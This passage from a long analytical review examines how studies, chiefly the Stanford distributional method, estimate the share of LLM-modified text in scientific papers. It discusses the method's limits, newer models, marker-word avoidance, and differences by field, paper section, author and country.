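Topaz and Bahl made a more general objection in a 2026 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. As Lee summarizes it, a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how common LLM use is, and researchers shouldn't use it to draw conclusions about what drives that use. The letter appears to respond to Siler's study of published articles rather than the Stanford study, and Siler replied in the same issue. But the objection applies to any estimate based on word frequencies.

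The Stanford team checked its method against mixtures to which it had added known amounts of GPT-3.5 text, so the method is better supported than a simple count of marker words. But calibrating α against real LLM use would require a large set of papers whose authors had recorded which sentences an LLM changed and how. Disclosure statements can't replace those records because very few authors include them.

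The estimates still have value. The false positive rate was low before ChatGPT, and α then rose steeply in computer science within two years. A change in human writing style is a poor explanation for such a large rise at that time. The objection is much stronger when applied to the exact level of α or to small differences between groups of authors. If one group adopted a more LLM-like style for some other reason, the method would overestimate its LLM use.

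A method that doesn't rely on word counts can check the level of the estimates. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, the biologist Richard She ran a newer detector called Pangram on full papers from 13 major biomedical journals. Pangram detected almost no AI-generated text in papers from 2021 to 2024, but classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of papers from 2025. By contrast, the Stanford estimate for the Nature portfolio was already 8.9% in September 2024.

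The two results may be compatible, because a detector that looks for AI-written passages can miss human sentences that an LLM has rephrased, and the two studies cover different sets of journals. Still, the detector's result is a reason to doubt that the 8.9% consists of passages ChatGPT wrote from scratch. At least a third of that figure may be false positives, and much of the rest could be human prose that an LLM reworded.

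### Would the method work on papers from 2026?

The Stanford model's LLM vocabulary came from GPT-3.5, which was the dominant chatbot model for about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5 was losing that position by the summer of 2024 because OpenAI had made a newer model, GPT-4o, available for free in May.

The words that LLMs make more common have changed since then. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 common English words through 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. It found 796 words that surged after 2022, including "underscore", "establish" and "exhibit", and 199 that declined, including "good", "show" and "happen". Another 71 rose and then fell, most clearly "delve", "realm", "endeavor", "signify" and "intricate".

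Words that kept rising outnumber those that fell back by about eleven to one, which helps a method that uses the full vocabulary. But the words that fell back include some of the method's strongest evidence, such as "realm" and "intricate", two of the four words that Liang and colleagues had singled out as most typical of LLM text. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, saw a similar split in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. Of the 80 terms they followed, some declined from 2024 to 2025 while others continued to increase.

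#### Newer models

One explanation is that LLMs have changed. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, revised July 2026) compared the word preferences of several OpenAI models. "Delve" was at or near the top for the early models, but the preference was much weaker in GPT-5.

Lee directly tested what this does to an old list of markers. The test used real English abstracts and others written by three LLMs, and counted how many contained a word from a fixed list of 33 markers typical of 2024 models. It also counted how many contained one of 47 words drawn from the English abstracts of Korean journals. The real abstracts came from those same journals, and the LLMs wrote theirs from the titles of real articles.

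| English abstracts | 33-word list | 47-word list |
|---|---|---|
| Real, 2022 | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| Real, 2024 | 33.0% | 28.5% |
| Real, 2025 | 40.4% | 48.6% |
| Real, 2026 | 30.3% | 64.0% |
| By EXAONE 3.5, a 2024 model | 100.0% | 94.9% |
| By Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model | 40.4% | 77.8% |
| By GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model | 26.3% | 75.8% |

Estimated LLM use fell by a quarter between 2025 and 2026 when measured with the older list, but kept rising when measured with the other. The older list also misses most of the abstracts that the two 2026 models wrote in full. The samples of LLM text are small, at 59 to 99 abstracts per model, but these differences are too large to be due to chance.

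The Stanford model would have the same problem, so it would probably underestimate LLM use in papers from 2026. The error should be smaller than with a list of 33 words, because the model uses the full vocabulary, which includes ordinary words that LLMs have continued to favor or avoid. Nobody appears to have run the original model on such recent papers, so we don't know how much smaller the error would be.

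#### Authors who avoid marker words

A different explanation is that authors learned to avoid words that look suspicious. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that the four words from the Stanford preprint began to decline in arXiv abstracts in April 2024, the month the preprint appeared. They argue that GPT-4o could not have caused this decline because it came out in May. Words that had drawn less attention, such as "significant" and "additionally", kept rising, while "is" and "are" kept falling.

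The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. The arXiv dataset keeps only the latest version of each abstract, so an abstract dated April may contain wording from later in the year. Bekkerman and colleagues think both newer models and public awareness contributed.

An author can easily avoid the words by telling the model not to use them or by deleting them afterward. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", those words became much less frequent but didn't disappear.

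Authors who avoid the famous LLM words would also push α down, but probably not by much if they avoid only those words. A sentence without "intricate" is weak evidence of human writing, because even GPT-3.5 leaves the word out of most sentences, and the rest of the LLM's wording remains. The Stanford results support this. The estimate for computer science abstracts rose by 5 points from February to September 2024, even as the four words were losing popularity. Geng and Trotta recommend basing estimates on common words because few readers would find a word like "significant" suspicious.

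Avoidance could be a bigger problem for comparisons between groups. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* raises the possibility that authors from different language backgrounds differ in how thoroughly they edit an LLM's suggestions. A group that edits more carefully would then appear to use LLMs less.

#### People who pick up LLM vocabulary

The last problem could make the estimates too high rather than too low. People who read a lot of LLM text may start using words that LLMs use unusually often, and the method would then count some sentences they wrote themselves as LLM-modified.

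Unscripted speech is a good place to look for this, because people can't paste chatbot text into a conversation. Yakura and colleagues analyzed more than 800,000 podcast episodes, using a classifier to select unscripted talk. For each word, they predicted how often speakers would have used it without ChatGPT, based on other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than predicted 13 to 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below the prediction, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than predicted.

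They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used a particular synonym, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in LLM-associated words in a smaller collection of podcasts, but did not establish whether exposure to AI caused it.

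The effect on α could be noticeable. In the podcast study, the use in speech of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most typically peaked about 50% above the prediction. In the one-word example from the previous section, a rise of that size in the human rate, from 1% to 1.5%, would give an α of 12.5% even with no LLM text. The real error should be far smaller, because the use of most words in speech hardly changed. Scientists' writing also may not change as much as podcasters' speech. But the validation tests can't detect this error, since all the test papers are older than ChatGPT.

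For papers from 2026, newer models and cautious authors would make the Stanford estimate too low, while imitation by human writers would make it too high. The evidence suggests that newer models are the largest of these problems. They are also the easiest to correct for, because researchers can produce new examples with whichever LLMs scientists are using. Researchers can't update the human examples in the same way, because no large collection of recent papers is certain to be free of LLM text. They must still use writing from 2022 or earlier, which becomes less representative of current human writing every year.

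## Which fields and which parts of papers had the most AI-modified text?

Computer science had the most LLM-modified text in September 2024, followed by electrical engineering and systems science. Mathematics had the least. In their journal article, Liang and colleagues give these estimates of α, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Field or source | Abstracts | Introductions |
|---|---|---|
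| Computer science | 22.5% (21.7–23.3) | 19.6% (19.2–20.0) |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 18.0% (16.7–19.3) | 18.4% (17.8–19.0) |
| Nature portfolio | 8.9% (8.2–9.6) | 9.4% (9.0–9.8) |
| Mathematics | 7.7% (7.1–8.3) | 4.1% (3.9–4.3) |

The article also plots curves for statistics, physics and bioRxiv, but its text doesn't give their values. All three rose more slowly than electrical engineering and faster than mathematics and the Nature portfolio. Briefly's digest gives 9.8% for physics, which fits that range.

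The estimated share of AI-modified text in computer science abstracts is about three times that in mathematics abstracts, and about four times after subtracting each field's estimate for November 2022. The estimate for mathematics introductions, 4.1%, is only 1.6 percentage points above the field's estimate from before ChatGPT, so the method detected hardly any LLM text in them.

Abstracts had a higher estimated share of AI-modified text than introductions in computer science, by 2.9 percentage points, and in mathematics, by 3.6 points. Introductions had a slightly higher share in electrical engineering and the Nature portfolio, but the confidence intervals overlap, so chance could account for the difference. Even the larger gaps are uncertain because the team used different models for abstracts and introductions, and either model's estimates could be off by as much as 3.5 points.

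The Nature portfolio figures also describe older writing than the rest, because authors can post a preprint as soon as they finish it, while a journal article must first pass peer review. *Nature Human Behaviour* took more than a year to accept the Stanford study. If the estimate for computer science abstracts rose steadily from the spring of 2023 to February 2024, it passed 8.9% in about September 2023, a year before the Nature portfolio reached that level. A year's delay could therefore explain much of the gap. But bioRxiv preprints have no such delay, and they also rose more slowly than computer science, so there was probably a real difference between the life sciences and computer science as well.

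### How quickly did the estimates rise?

The estimates began to rise sharply about five months after ChatGPT's release. Part of that lag is probably the time it takes to finish and post a paper. Zou told Stanford HAI that "a rapid, linear increase" followed, and that its size and speed surprised him most.

The preprint's estimates for February 2024 allow a comparison between roughly the first ten months of the rise and the next seven. The monthly rates below assume no change before May 2023.

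| Abstracts | February 2024 | September 2024 | Points per month to February 2024 | Points per month, February to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 17.5% | 22.5% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 14.4% | 18.0% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Nature portfolio | 6.3% | 8.9% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mathematics | 4.9% | 7.7% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The share of AI-modified text in the two leading fields grew less than half as fast as before, while the share in mathematics and the Nature portfolio kept growing at least as fast. This comparison is rough because the team recalculated its estimates for the journal version and used a different set of Nature portfolio papers.

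The apparent slowdown in computer science could mean that most of the computer scientists who wanted to use an LLM already did. It could also be partly an illusion, since many users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o during those months and some authors began to avoid the best-known marker words. But newer models should have slowed the apparent growth in every field, and mathematics shows no sign of a slowdown, so at least some of the slowdown in computer science is probably real.

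Liang's dissertation estimates that, outside science, LLMs accounted for up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases, about 18% in consumer complaints about financial companies and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases by late 2024. Growth in these shares seemed to have leveled off by 2024, which Liang attributes either to saturation or to newer models whose writing is harder to recognize. Computer science abstracts had about as large a share of LLM text as corporate press releases, while mathematics abstracts had a much smaller share than any of the three.

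The estimated share of AI-modified text in electrical engineering introductions rose from 12.4% in February to 18.4% in September, which doesn't suggest a slowdown. The rise was larger than in computer science abstracts. In February, the share was 2 points lower in electrical engineering introductions than in the field's abstracts, but by September it had caught up.

The February figures for the other introductions are less reliable because Liang and colleagues report them inconsistently in the preprint. They give 15.3% in one place and 15.5% in another for computer science, and 3.5% and 3.9% for mathematics. The largest discrepancy is for the Nature portfolio, at 6.4% and 4.3%, so the share in its introductions rose by either 3 or 5 percentage points by September.

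### Which parts of a paper had the most?

Because the estimates were highest in computer science, the team looked at those papers in more detail. It took 2,000 papers per quarter and estimated α separately for abstracts, introductions, related work (where authors discuss earlier research), methods, experiments and conclusions. The estimates were highest for abstracts and lowest for experiments. Introductions, related work and conclusions had higher estimates than methods.

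Electrical engineering showed a similar pattern in smaller samples, which averaged 440 methods sections and 469 experiments sections per quarter. The team plots the results for both fields but doesn't state the values for methods, experiments or conclusions, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

The 22.5% estimate for computer science abstracts is too high for whole papers. An abstract is a short paragraph, while the methods and experiments sections, which had less AI-modified text, take up many pages. The team doesn't give the values needed to calculate how much lower the estimate for a whole paper would be.

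Liang and colleagues suggest that authors use LLMs for abstracts because LLMs are good at summarizing. This explanation fits the high estimates for conclusions and related work, which are also mostly summary. It fits less well with electrical engineering and the Nature portfolio, where introductions had about as much LLM text as abstracts in September 2024.

The same pattern could have other explanations. A methods section records exact settings and procedures, so it matters more if an LLM changes a sentence's meaning while rewording it. Much of the text is also technical terms and numbers, which leaves less for an LLM to rephrase. The team didn't ask authors which parts they had used an LLM for, or why.

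The comparison also depends on having suitable examples of LLM writing for each part of a paper. Thelwall and Kousha found that some LLM-associated words, such as "enhanced", are more characteristic of abstracts, while others, such as "leveraged", are more characteristic of full texts. A model built on abstracts could therefore misjudge a methods section. The Stanford team doesn't explain how it modeled parts other than abstracts and introductions, though its GPT-3.5 prompt suggests that it generated examples from several of them.

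### Why was computer science ahead?

The team suggests that computer science papers had the most AI-modified text mainly because computer scientists know LLMs well and have easy access to them, and because they are under pressure to publish quickly in a fast-moving field.

The evidence that familiarity with LLMs may explain computer science's lead comes from other research, which found that computer scientists adopt AI tools more readily than other researchers and that people who know AI better tend to be more confident in it. The Stanford data don't include authors' experience with LLMs, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the possible reasons for the lead.

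Zou emphasized competition when Stanford HAI asked about the gap between fields. He said submissions to AI conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS had risen sharply, and some authors may feel they have to write more and faster to keep up. The study has some indirect evidence for this, because α was higher for computer scientists who posted more preprints. But that comparison is within computer science. It doesn't show that pressure explains the gap between computer science and mathematics, because the team didn't measure pressure in both fields.

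The 14.8-point gap between the two fields' abstracts is unlikely to come from a problem with the method. The validation error was much smaller, at most 3.5 points, even for mathematics, where the distinctive writing style might make LLM text harder to detect.

If familiarity with LLMs mainly let computer scientists start using them earlier, other fields should have begun to catch up, and there are signs that they did. In the journals that Thelwall and Kousha examined, LLM use appeared to be higher in the social sciences, electronic engineering and environmental science, and lower in the life sciences. The Stanford study covers almost no social science, so its ranking leaves out fields that may have used LLMs heavily. Social scientists and environmental scientists don't generally build LLMs, so expertise in the technology can't be the only factor.

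Physics may also have changed position since September 2024, when it was well behind computer science in the Stanford data. Physics World (2026) reports that an analysis of 5.2 million journal papers from 2021 to 2025, led by Yi Bu of Peking University, found a dramatic rise in every discipline and "especially physics". The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different papers and years, but the order of the fields in the Stanford data may not last.

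### Does 22.5% mean one paper in five?

The figure of 22.5% is a share of sentences. Take 1,000 computer science abstracts with 8 sentences each, which makes 8,000 sentences. If α is 22.5%, LLMs modified 1,800 of them. Those 1,800 sentences could be spread over the abstracts in many ways:

| Abstracts with LLM-modified text | Modified sentences in each | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 225 | 8 | 22.5% |
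| 450 | 4 | 45% |
| 900 | 2 | 90% |

At least 22.5% of the abstracts must contain modified sentences, because no abstract has more than 8 sentences. The share could be as high as 100% if 800 of the abstracts had two modified sentences each and the other 200 had one each.

The study can't distinguish these cases because its model doesn't use information about which abstract each sentence came from. Shuffling the 8,000 sentences and regrouping them into 1,000 new abstracts wouldn't change the estimate.

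The 22.5% figure covers only abstracts, so it excludes papers in which ChatGPT rewrote the introduction but not the abstract. Even if LLMs had rewritten some abstracts entirely and left the rest alone, "one in five" would be true only of abstracts.

Other publications have repeated the mistake in the *Science* headline. Kazinform's *22% of computer science papers may contain AI-generated text, study finds* (2025) cites *Science* and makes the mistake in both its headline and its text. *The Silent Revolution*, a United Nations University blog post, also gives the result as one-fifth of computer science papers. In July 2026, *AI in transplantation*, an editorial in a medical journal, still gave it as "up to 22% of abstracts in computer science".

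Researchers who study LLM use have made the same mistake. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* describes the preprint's estimates as fractions of LLM-assisted papers. The mistake matters because that study estimates the share of biomedical abstracts that LLMs helped write, so setting its result beside the Stanford figures makes them look like measurements of the same thing.

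The Stanford team is partly responsible for the confusion between papers and sentences. The journal article's abstract reports growth in "computer science papers (up to 22%)" without mentioning sentences. The methods section first defines α as a fraction of documents and only later explains that the main results use sentences. Zou told Stanford HAI that "nearly a fifth of papers" used LLM modification.

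The error usually makes LLM use look rarer than it was, but it can also exaggerate that use. The estimate includes text that scientists wrote and an LLM then reworked, so concluding that AI wrote a fifth of all computer science papers goes much too far.

### Polishing or writing from an outline?

The estimate of 22.5% also doesn't show whether LLMs polished authors' drafts or wrote from their notes. Liang's dissertation reports a test of how much this affects α, in which the team had an LLM process abstracts from the five arXiv categories in three ways. Proofreading, as in the test described earlier, added about 1 point to α. Restructuring, in which the LLM reorganized and rewrote the text but kept the scientific ideas, brought the estimate to around 50%. When the LLM wrote the abstracts from minimal instructions, such as a few bullet points, the estimate reached as much as 97%. The LLM had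 processed every abstract in each case, so a restructured abstract counts about half as much toward α as a generated one.

These results give a rough idea of what could explain the 22.5% estimate for computer science abstracts in September 2024, which was 20.1 points higher than in November 2022. If the effect on α is proportional to the amount of text affected, LLMs could have caused this rise by generating about 21% of the text or by restructuring about 42% of it. With a mixture of the two, the share would be between those figures. Light proofreading could also have affected much of the remaining text without changing the estimate.

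The same calculation for February 2024 gives about 32% if all the LLM text was restructured. That is close to the 35% Geng and Trotta estimated for abstracts from a few weeks earlier, using ordinary revision as their standard. This rough agreement supports the view that the two teams disagreed mainly because they assumed different kinds of LLM use.

The dissertation concludes that α should be read as a lower bound on LLM use. This reading is reasonable for computer science, where false positives are a small part of the estimate and any restructured text counts for only about half. It is less safe for mathematics, where false positives could make up a third of the 7.7% estimate.

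Researchers seem to have used LLMs more for editing than for drafting. In a survey of 5,229 researchers from March to May 2024, listed in Kobak's literature overview, 28% reported using an LLM to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. These are percentages of researchers, not sentences, and some of the editing may have been too light to affect α. Still, if computer scientists had similar habits, LLMs had probably reworked well over 22.5% of the text in their abstracts and written well under 22.5% from scratch.

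## Which authors and papers relied on it most?

Within computer science, α was higher for authors who posted many preprints, for papers that closely resembled another paper, and for shorter papers. Liang and colleagues found this by splitting the field's arXiv papers into two groups in several ways and estimating α for each group. They report these figures for abstracts in September 2024:

| How the team split the papers | Higher α | Lower α | Gap in points |
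|---|---|---|---|
| First author's preprints per year | 22.9% (three or more) | 20.0% (two or fewer) | 2.9 |
| Similarity to the closest other paper | 23.0% (more similar) | 18.7% (less similar) | 4.3 |
| Length of the full paper | 22.0% (up to 5,000 words) | 19.3% (longer) | 2.7 |

The team plots these results by quarter, so the figures probably cover July to September. That would help explain why the estimates for short and long papers are both below 22.5%, the estimate for September alone.

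The similarity gap is about a fifth of the 20.1-point rise in α for computer science abstracts after November 2022, and the other two gaps are each about a seventh. Even the papers least similar to others had an α of 18.7%, more than twice the estimate for mathematics, so an author's field mattered much more than any of these characteristics.

These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Based on the published confidence intervals, the similarity gap is probably between 3.3 and 5.3 points, and the other two gaps are probably at least 1.5 points. Those two are smaller than the largest validation error, 3.5 points, but the same model produced both estimates in each pair, so an error that affects both groups equally would cancel out. An error would remain if one group's unassisted writing were closer to LLM style.

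Liang and colleagues repeated the comparisons within computer vision, machine learning and computational linguistics. The gaps for preprint frequency and similarity appeared in all three subfields. The length gap appeared in computer vision and machine learning, but they found no consistent difference between short and long papers in computational linguistics. They suggest that the sample was too small, because they had measured the full length of only some papers.

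### Do LLMs make authors more prolific?

For each paper, the team counted how many computer science preprints its first author had posted as first author that year. Counts for 2024 were incomplete, so the team sorted the 2024 papers by their first authors' 2023 counts. The gap in introductions, 20.9% against 17.8%, was about the same as in abstracts.

Liang and colleagues again point to the pressure to publish quickly, but people who save time on writing can also post more papers. Kusumegi found that LLM use accelerated researchers' output. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), a blog post about that work, reports a 36.2% increase in preprints relative to researchers who hadn't adopted LLMs.

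Because the team used counts from 2023, LLM use in 2024 can't have caused the difference in output. But many people who used an LLM in 2024 had probably started the year before, so LLMs could still have made them more prolific.

Biomedical papers seem to show the opposite pattern. In *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) applied the Stanford method to the introductions and discussions of two million papers from PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical research. Estimated AI use rose less when the corresponding author, who usually oversees the work, was in the top 5% of the subfield by number of publications or citations, or had been publishing for more than 15 years.

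Both results can be true because Liu and colleagues counted publications over a whole career, while the Stanford team counted preprints in a single year. A doctoral student who posts three preprints in a year is a frequent poster in the Stanford study but a less established author in Liu's. Publication record mattered much less for first authors, who usually write the draft. In non-English-speaking countries, the rise was only 0.4 points smaller for the most-published first authors than for the rest.

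Liu and colleagues also tested whether familiarity with AI makes a difference, and found an extra increase of about 1.2 points among authors who had published AI research before 2023. This supports the idea that computer scientists used LLMs more because they knew them better, but the effect is much smaller than the 14.8-point gap between computer science and mathematics.

### Do LLMs make papers more alike?

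To measure similarity, the Stanford team used an OpenAI model to turn each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates. Texts with similar content or wording have coordinates close together. The team found the distance from each abstract to its nearest neighbor and split the papers at the median distance.

LLMs could have caused the similarity. If many authors have the same model rewrite their abstracts, their writing will converge. Some may want this because they think the LLM's style sounds more prestigious than their own. But the similarity could also have come first. In a crowded research area, several teams study the same problem and write similar papers, and they may use an LLM to try to publish first.

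Liang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by measuring how close papers were to publications from 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected them. If crowding were the cause, papers with high LLM use should be closer to the 2022 publications than papers with low LLM use, because they would come from areas that were already crowded. The distances were about the same for both groups, but the groups differed more when the team measured distances among papers from 2023. The team considers this suggestive evidence that LLMs made papers more alike.

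A research area can become crowded within a year, which weakens this argument. Many computer scientists began studying ChatGPT and similar models in 2023. Their papers would have had few close neighbors in 2022 and many in 2023, and these researchers were probably keen users of LLMs. That would produce the same pattern even if LLMs had no effect on the writing. The checks within subfields don't solve the problem, because a subfield such as computational linguistics contains both LLM research and older topics.

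Even if LLMs did cause the similarity, they may have changed only the style. Two abstracts on different problems could move closer together because the same model polished both. Researchers could test this by having an LLM rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and measuring how much the distances between them shrink.

### Why would shorter papers have more?

The team counted every word of each paper, including its appendices. Computer science conferences usually limit the length of the main text, so a longer paper probably has more material in its appendices. Liang and colleagues suggest that researchers trying to produce many papers may write shorter ones and rely more on LLMs than researchers with more comprehensive work.

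Word count is a crude measure of how comprehensive a paper is, since an appendix can contain anything from proofs to routine tables. The pattern also didn't hold in one of the three subfields, so the evidence is weaker for length than for the other two characteristics.

None of these comparisons shows what caused the difference, because authors chose for themselves whether to use an LLM. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that other factors, such as research topic, could explain the results. If frequent posters also tend to write short papers in crowded areas, the three gaps partly describe the same people and can't be added together.

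### Which countries used LLMs most?

On bioRxiv, papers from China and continental Europe had slightly higher estimates of AI-written text than those from North America and the UK. In computer science, the estimates were similar across these regions by the end of the study, although China had the largest relative increase once the team allowed for false positives. The team left out Africa and South America because it had too few papers from them.

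Using LLMs for help with English is a plausible reason for the difference between regions on bioRxiv. In computer science, familiarity with LLMs and pressure to publish may have given authors in every region a reason to use them, which would make any difference due to language smaller. The regions are also a poor guide to authors' first languages because the team sorted papers by where authors worked, so a doctoral student from Beijing working at Stanford counts as North American.

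Liu and colleagues found a clearer difference in biomedical papers. From 2021 to 2024, α rose from 4% to 20% in non-English-speaking countries and from 6% to 17% in English-speaking ones. They describe this as growth of about 400% and 183%, which exaggerates the contrast because the starting figures predate ChatGPT and so are almost entirely false positives. The increases were 16 and 11 percentage points. After controlling for journal, subfield and other factors, Liu and colleagues found an average difference of about 2 points since ChatGPT's release.

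The false positives were slightly higher for English-speaking countries, so the method doesn't appear to share the bias of the detectors that mislabeled TOEFL essays. If anything, the raw estimates make the difference between English-speaking and other countries look too small.

Liu and colleagues also compared each country's increase in α with its score on an index of adults' English skills. The rank correlation was −0.65, where −1 would mean that a lower score always came with a larger increase. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, the average estimate rose from 4% to 14% for China but only from 5% to 8% for the Netherlands, which ranks first in the index.

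The most recent country figures come from the 2026 study of PMC papers by Lena Holzwarth, Rita González-Márquez and Kobak. They are shares of papers with any sign of LLM use, so they can't be compared directly with α:

| First author's country | Share of papers in 2025 | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 85% | 2 |
| China | 82% | 2 |
| Taiwan | 80% | 4 |
| Iran | 78% | 3 |
| Spain | 70% | 7 |
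| India | 69% | 5 |
| Japan | 55% | 4 |
| Germany | 53% | 4 |
| United States | 39% | 5 |
| France | 33% | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 28% | 7 |
| All mainly English-speaking countries | 37% | 3 |
| All other countries | 72% | 2 |

The broad contrast is convincing, but not the exact order. The UK estimate has a standard error of 7 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 14% to 42%. Estimates for English-speaking countries are especially uncertain because the method measures the fall in the share of papers with no LLM-associated words. In 2022 that share was only 8% in those countries, compared with 21% elsewhere, so it had little room to fall. The team also used the same list of words for every country, which may have made some estimates too low.

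Language probably isn't the only reason for the differences. Japanese and Korean are both very different from English, yet the estimate for Japan is 30 points below the one for South Korea. Switzerland, at 67%, is well above Germany and France, though its standard error is 7 points.

Sentence structure provides evidence that doesn't depend on a list of LLM words. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, measured the complexity of 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. In 2024, words became longer and sentences simpler. The change was greater in abstracts by Chinese authors at Chinese institutions than in those by authors with English names at American and British institutions. Abstracts by Japanese and Korean authors changed similarly to those by Chinese authors, while those by German and French authors showed little or no consistent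 change.

To check whether LLMs could be responsible, Lin and colleagues had ChatGPT polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers wrote in 2020. ChatGPT produced the same combination of longer words and simpler sentences, and so did other LLMs and different prompts. Polishing also had this effect on abstracts by native English speakers, so the larger shift among Chinese authors is consistent with more frequent or heavier LLM use. However, names are an imperfect guide to language background, and the software that classified them was right about 85% of the time.

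### Institutions and publishers

Lower-ranked institutions also appear to use LLMs more. Siler compared articles published by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS and found more LLM-associated language in those from lower-ranked institutions than in those from elite universities. Economic development and closeness to English as a primary language were important predictors of regional differences.

Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in biomedicine, where the estimates rose less at the world's top 100 institutions. Lower-ranked institutions in English-speaking countries had about the same increase as top institutions in other countries. Scientists whose universities pay for editors have less need of ChatGPT, and Liu and colleagues suggest that access to writing support and training may matter.

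Siler also found higher rates at young for-profit publishers, which among these four must mean MDPI and Frontiers. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* supports this. It compares word use with earlier trends to estimate a minimum for the share of abstracts that LLMs helped write. In 2024, this minimum was 19% for MDPI and 18% for Frontiers, compared with 11% for all the biomedical abstracts in the study.

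This may be because these publishers attract more authors from countries where LLM use is common, rather than because they encourage it. In *Sensors*, an MDPI journal, the minimum was 24% overall but 33% for papers from South Korea. The highest figure in the study, 38%, was for computational papers from China, so field and country seem to matter together.

### Do LLMs make publishing fairer?

Scientists who write in a second language spend more time on their papers, and reviewers are more likely to criticize their English. An LLM can translate or polish a draft for far less than a professional editor would charge. Thelwall and Kousha welcome this use because it makes publishing easier for people who don't speak English.

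LLM use may have helped authors publish more. Liu and colleagues found that authors whose α rose most tended to publish slightly more papers afterward. Among authors whose α rose little, those in English-speaking countries published more than others, but this gap shrank as LLM use increased and was no longer statistically significant at high levels of use. These findings are only correlations, and authors who were already becoming more productive may have adopted LLMs sooner.

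Better English won't help as much if reviewers hold the LLM's style against the author. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) studied 76,453 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, the machine learning conference, from 2018 to 2024. Haley Lepp also co-wrote the Stanford study. Papers with more authors in countries where English is less widely spoken received lower scores, more criticism of their writing and less praise for it. These differences remained after Lepp and Smith adjusted for reviewers' comments on other qualities, such as novelty and accuracy.

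These differences narrowed slightly after ChatGPT's release, but for most groups the change was small enough to be due to chance. China was an exception, and its authors no longer appeared to receive harsher ratings than everyone else. The study can't show whether ChatGPT caused the improvement, or fully separate bias from a fair response to unclear writing. Some of the later reviews may also contain LLM text.

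The interviews give more direct evidence of bias. Lepp and Smith spoke to 14 people involved in the conference, 13 of whom were not native English speakers. Several said that as reviewers they took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a non-native author, and sometimes as a reason to doubt the science. As the mistakes became rarer, some began to treat words such as "delve" in the same way. One reviewer remarked, "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" after admitting that both mistakes and LLM wording reduced their trust in a paper.

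Authors who expect this reaction have to remove the LLM's style after using it to fix their English. Some may also have lost human help. One interviewee said that senior students and a supervisor used to correct the wording of drafts, but now comment mostly on the larger points and leave paraphrasing and grammar to the author. These interviews show how bias could persist even when the grammar improves, but fourteen volunteers are too few to tell how common these experiences are.

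In Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025), Lepp objects that treating LLMs as the solution makes authors responsible for a problem that lies with reviewers. Lepp and Smith would prefer more publishing in languages other than English and more conferences for local scientists. Those changes would address the cause more directly, but authors facing deadlines can use LLMs now.

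LLM wording is also weak evidence of where an author works. In the PMC study, about 68% of the papers that the team could classify by country came from outside the mainly English-speaking countries. If that proportion also held in 2025, the estimates of 72% and 37% imply that signs of LLM use in a biomedical paper would raise the probability that it came from outside those countries only from 68% to 81%. In computer science, the evidence should be even weaker, because the Stanford study found similar levels of LLM-modified text in every region it compared.

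## How common is AI-assisted writing now, and why do the estimates differ?

By the end of 2025, most new biomedical papers contained some AI-assisted writing. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak analyzed 1,194,287 papers from PubMed Central (PMC). They estimated that the share with signs of AI assistance rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. Siler covered a wider range of subjects and estimated a lower share, with signs of LLM influence in 12% of articles from 2023 and 57% from 2025.

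Other studies extend into 2026. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, estimate that 87% of astronomy papers posted to arXiv in the first half of the year were AI-assisted. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, ran an AI-text detector on one prose passage from each paper in a large sample of computer science papers. It flagged 42.5% of the passages from January to August 2026, compared with 4.3% of those from 2024.

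These figures are all far above the Stanford team's 22.5%, but only part of the difference is growth in AI-assisted writing, because the 22.5% is a share of sentences and the other figures are not.

### The frequency gap

The simplest way to estimate LLM use from vocabulary is to compare how often a word appears with how often it would have appeared without LLMs. The word "these" was in 50% of PMC abstracts in December 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a straight line to the word's monthly frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to predict that the figure would have been 33% without LLMs. The difference of 17 percentage points is the frequency gap.

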